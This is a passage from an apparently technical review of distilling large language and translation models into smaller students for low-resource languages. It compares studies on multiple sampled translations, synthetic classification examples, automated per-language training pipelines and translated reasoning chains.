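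The Gondi comparison exaggerates the value of distillation. The student scored 14.2 and a similar transformer trained on the real pairs scored 1.2, but the researchers had tuned the transformer's settings for Odia, with a million pairs. The transformer scored only 0.8 with 140,000 Assamese pairs, which suggests that training failed, since Araabi and Monz reached 14.3 with just 5,000 German–English pairs after tuning.

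### Several translations of each sentence

Beam search produces one standard translation of each sentence, so when there are few source sentences, the student may never see many of the words it will need. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, had the teacher generate up to ten translations of each sentence. The teachers were the 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameter versions of NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, and the students had 65 million parameters.

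The experiments covered seven translation directions among English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, starting from 100,000 source sentences. They compared beam search with sampling, which draws each word at random from the likelier candidates. Sampling produced worse translations. For English to Swahili, the smaller teacher scored 59.2 on a version of chrF with beam search and 49 to 51 with sampling. Students trained on one sampled translation per sentence were also generally worse than those trained on one beam-search translation, but when each sentence had ten translations, the students trained on sampled text generally did better. Ten translations also gave better results than one in every direction, and the difference was significant in all but English to Igbo.

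The researchers checked whether the gain came from one especially good translation among the ten. When they kept only the best of each ten, according to an automatic quality score, the student did no better than with a single sampled translation. The variety itself was useful, because ten samples show the student that *Auto* and *Wagen* are both possible and roughly how often each occurs.

Sampling several translations of each sentence mostly makes up for having too few source sentences. When Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues increased the source text to a million sentences, sampling no longer consistently beat beam search, though training on several translations still worked better than training on one. They attribute this to vocabulary. Until the training text contained about 87% of the Swahili test words, or 95% of the English ones, adding words helped even if the translations got worse.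 After that, improving the translations helped more than adding words.

Training on several translations of each sentence also reduced a side effect of distillation. A teacher's most probable translation reflects its biases, including biases about whether a chief executive is a man or a woman. On a test of gender in English-to-Swahili translation, the teacher scored 52.9, a student trained on one translation per sentence scored 49.2, and students trained on ten sampled translations per sentence scored 51.7.

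Training on teacher-written text doesn't remove the brittleness that *Too Brittle To Touch* describes. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues used only one student size, so their results can't show whether extra translations make the choice of student design less risky.

### Synthetic examples for classification

For classification, the teacher can write the inputs as well as the labels. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3 70B to write examples in 11 languages for three tasks: classifying sentiment (two classes), news-style topics (seven) and the intent behind requests to a voice assistant (ten). They counted Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh as low-resource. They gave the model ten real examples as a guide, had it check its own output, and collected 200 examples per class.

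They then used up to 400 of these examples to improve smaller models in three ways: fine-tuning XLM-R, placing the examples in the prompt of a language model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuning that language model on them. With as few as 50 synthetic examples, the smaller models were more accurate on average than Llama-3 70B, the model that generated the examples, when it answered without any examples. The table shows the average lead in percentage points with all the examples, using Llama-3.1 8B as the small language model.

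| Small model | Low-resource languages | English and German |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | +13 | +5 to +6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, examples in the prompt | +15 | +9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | +18 | +11 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On intent, small models gained up to 40 points in the low-resource languages and needed only ten examples to outperform the generator. On sentiment, fine-tuned XLM-R never outperformed the generator, and in English and German it stayed about five points behind.

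Overfitting can't explain why the 70B model did worse than the small models, because it never trained on the task. The 8B model that only read the examples gained 15 points without any change to its weights, so reduced overfitting can't explain its lead either. The examples probably taught the small models where the boundaries between each dataset's classes lie. Some of that information was in the ten real examples in the generator's prompt, which the baseline was not given. A fairer baseline would be the 70B model given the same ten examples or fine-tuned on the synthetic ones.

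Pecher and colleagues found that students fine-tuned on synthetic text quickly overfitted it. Some runs ended up worse than guessing, and accuracy sometimes fell when the number of examples rose from 150 to 200. Fine-tuning on human examples failed less often. Human and synthetic data were about equally useful up to 100 examples, but at 400 the human data was ahead by up to ten points in the low- and medium-resource languages. The generator repeats itself, so each further example adds less.

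They also tested sarcasm detection in English, an unusual task in a language with plenty of text. Fine-tuned XLM-R beat the generator by 12 F1 points, so the gain depends on both the language and how well the large model already does the task.

### General-purpose models for 54 languages

*Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, so a developer enters only the name of a language. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, generates topics and everyday situations, writes requests in the language and answers them. It also writes questions about real web pages in the language and translates 15,000 English conversations. The student, IBM's Granite 4 Micro, has about 3 billion parameters and trains on 34,000 to 50,000 of these examples. The process costs less than $50 per language.

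They did this for 54 languages and compared each student with the same model before training. On average, accuracy rose by 9.9 points on reading comprehension, 8.8 on topic classification and 1.9 on general knowledge questions. Translation improved by 8.5 chrF++ points into English and 13.1 from English. The number of languages tested ranged from 10 for general knowledge to all 54 for translation.

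For 14 languages, students were also trained on smaller sets, averaging 6.5 million tokens per language. The full sets had 23 to 77 million tokens and included the teacher's reasoning. The table gives mean scores.

| Test | Before training | 6.5 million tokens | All the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 41.8 | 42.4 | 48.8 |
| General knowledge | 33.7 | 34.1 | 35.3 |
| Topic classification | 66.5 | 65.5 | 74.9 |
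| Translation into English | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.9 |
| Translation from English | 20.0 | 18.4 | 30.7 |

Training on the smaller sets didn't improve the students overall and made them worse at translation. A classifier can benefit from 50 examples because it has little to learn beyond the task, but a general model that also has to learn a language needs far more. Devine and colleagues don't know how much data would be enough.

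In Telugu, the original model scored higher on four of five tests, but by less than a point each time, so the training neither helped nor did much harm. In Bengali, it was better at translation by 2.4 points into English and 0.9 from English. Granite already handled both languages fairly well, with over 85% accuracy on topic classification. Languages with lower starting scores generally gained more. The correlation between starting score and gain was −0.86 for topic classification, but only about −0.4 for translation and close to zero for reading comprehension. Some of this pattern would appear even without real improvement, because a model that scores low by chance before training will tend to score higher afterwards.

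Native speakers of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba also compared answers to 80 conversational prompts without knowing which model had written them. They mostly preferred the trained models. All three speakers were among the researchers, so this is weaker evidence than an outside panel would give.

### Translated or distilled reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and hardly any such text exists outside English and Chinese. A developer can have a teacher reason directly in the target language, or translate its English reasoning. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in nine languages.

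They had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into each language. For the other approach, they made DeepSeek-R1 reason in the target language and kept sampling until they had 1,000 solutions that passed a language check. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each set. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same model on 20,000 English solutions. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, when reasoning in the language of the question.

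| Language | 20,000 English solutions | 1,000 translated | 1,000 distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.2 | 59.5 | 48.0 |
| Thai | 52.9 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Marathi | 31.5 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| Telugu | 15.5 | 34.0 | 35.9 |

On average across this test and two mathematics tests, translated solutions beat distilled ones by 24 points in Chinese, 9 in French and 1 to 4 in most other languages. The distilled ones were better overall only in Marathi. Both sets came from the same teacher, so the difference suggests that DeepSeek-R1 reasons better in English than in other languages, and that translation keeps more of that skill.

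In French, 20,000 English examples were more useful than 1,000 French ones, because the student could apply what it learned in English. In Telugu, 1,000 examples in the language more than doubled the score. On a set of competition mathematics problems, translated examples raised the score from 3.3% to 15.3%, and distilled examples raised it to 13.7%. A few examples in one language can therefore let a model use skills it already has in another. The students were all the same size, so size does not explain these differences.

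### Size, data or the teacher's knowledge

If smaller size explained the gains, small models trained on the real labels should already beat large ones. Nityasya and colleagues included this control in their 2022 experiments on Indonesian, training small models in three ways: on the labels, on the BERT teacher's outputs for the same sentences, and on its outputs for a larger pool that added sentences from other datasets without their labels. The table gives mean F1 scores on six tagging tasks, such as finding names, with 1,672 to 10,955 training sentences.

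| Student | Parameters | Labels | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's outputs, more sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 4 million | 68.5 | 79.0 | 83.3 |
| BERT-Mini | 11 million | 71.3 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| BERT-Small | 29 million | 71.7 | 83.1 | 86.0 |

The teacher, with 110 million parameters, scored 87.8. Among models trained on labels, each reduction in size lowered the average score, and training on the teacher's outputs recovered most of the loss. On the smallest dataset, BERT-Small scored 32.9 with labels, 60.4 with the teacher's outputs and 71.1 with the additional sentences, compared with 75.8 for the teacher. The teacher had learned Indonesian from about 240 million sentences, while the students started from random weights, so much of what they gained from the teacher was probably knowledge of the language.

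Adding sentences from the other datasets could also do harm. On a set of customer questions to a telephone company, it lowered a convolutional student's score from 91.0 to 84.1.

*CycleDistill* (Halder, Jayakumar and Dabre, 2025) compared students of different sizes on translation into English. A large language model translated 20,000 sentences, then served as the teacher for a copy of itself and for a smaller model. The copy of Gemma 2 9B improved from 41.4 to 61.1 chrF on Bengali and from 39.9 to 60.2 on Malayalam, while the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student reached 50.9 and 48.3. Among the Llama students, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 on Hindi and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.8. The larger model recovered to 50.3 in the next round, so its low score was more likely due to unstable training than to its size.

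A model that gains 20 points from training on its own translations has probably learned to follow the task, since those translations can't have taught it much new about the language. Before any training, Gemma 9B's score on Malayalam fell from 39.9 to 14.5 when the prompt included four example translations, which suggests that it was mishandling the instructions.

Smaller model size is therefore a poor explanation for gains from teacher-written text. Ahia and colleagues also found that pruning African-language translation models helped little on familiar kinds of text. The effects of the amount of text and the teacher's knowledge are harder to separate, because each extra sentence also conveys some of that knowledge. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues come closest to isolating the amount, since they kept the teacher and source sentences fixed and added only translations. Barua and colleagues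 come closest to isolating the teacher's knowledge, since they compared equal numbers of examples from one teacher working in its strongest language or a weaker one. Both factors had an effect. Pecher and colleagues' comparison of human and synthetic examples suggests that the two also differ in how varied the text is.

### When the teacher barely knows the language

Halder and colleagues repeated their experiment on Nepali, in which Llama has some ability, and on Manipuri in Meitei script, in which it has very little. In each round, the latest version of the 8-billion-parameter model retranslated the sentences for the next round of training. The table gives chrF scores for translations made without examples in the prompt.

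| Model | Round | Nepali | Manipuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Before training | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| | First | 38.6 | 18.5 |
| | Third | 33.2 | 17.9 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Before training | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| | First | 48.6 | 18.6 |
| | Third | 41.2 | 17.5 |

Distillation made a poor Nepali translation model usable, but barely improved Manipuri translation. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B also failed to produce usable Manipuri training data. In Cotter and colleagues' bound, nearly all the error for Manipuri came from the teacher, and extra text can't reduce that error.

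Bambara lies between these cases. NLLB-200 translates it poorly, and its probabilities are spread over many words. For Bambara to Swahili, Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues got worse students from five or ten beam-search translations per sentence than from three, probably because the extra ones were unlikely and often wrong. Sampling 256 candidates and keeping those most similar to the others worked better, because it filters out unusual mistakes. But they picked candidates with nearly the same measure they used for evaluation, and the advantage was less clear on BLEU.

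*Kakugo* says its method would produce nothing useful for a language like Kalamang, which the teacher doesn't know. Its 54 languages don't test this limit, since the researchers added 40 of them to the main group partly because each had at least 50,000 web documents. Chuvash was the only language in which the original model did best on every test, and the teacher's weak Chuvash is one possible reason.

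Repeating the process can make a weak teacher's errors worse, because each round trains the model on mistakes from the previous one. The smaller Llama's Bengali score fell from 46.0 after the first round to 34.3 and then 26.1. Halder and colleagues found that a single round of faulty text could lower scores by 30 to 40 points, although a later round of training on accurate synthetic translations could recover much of the loss.
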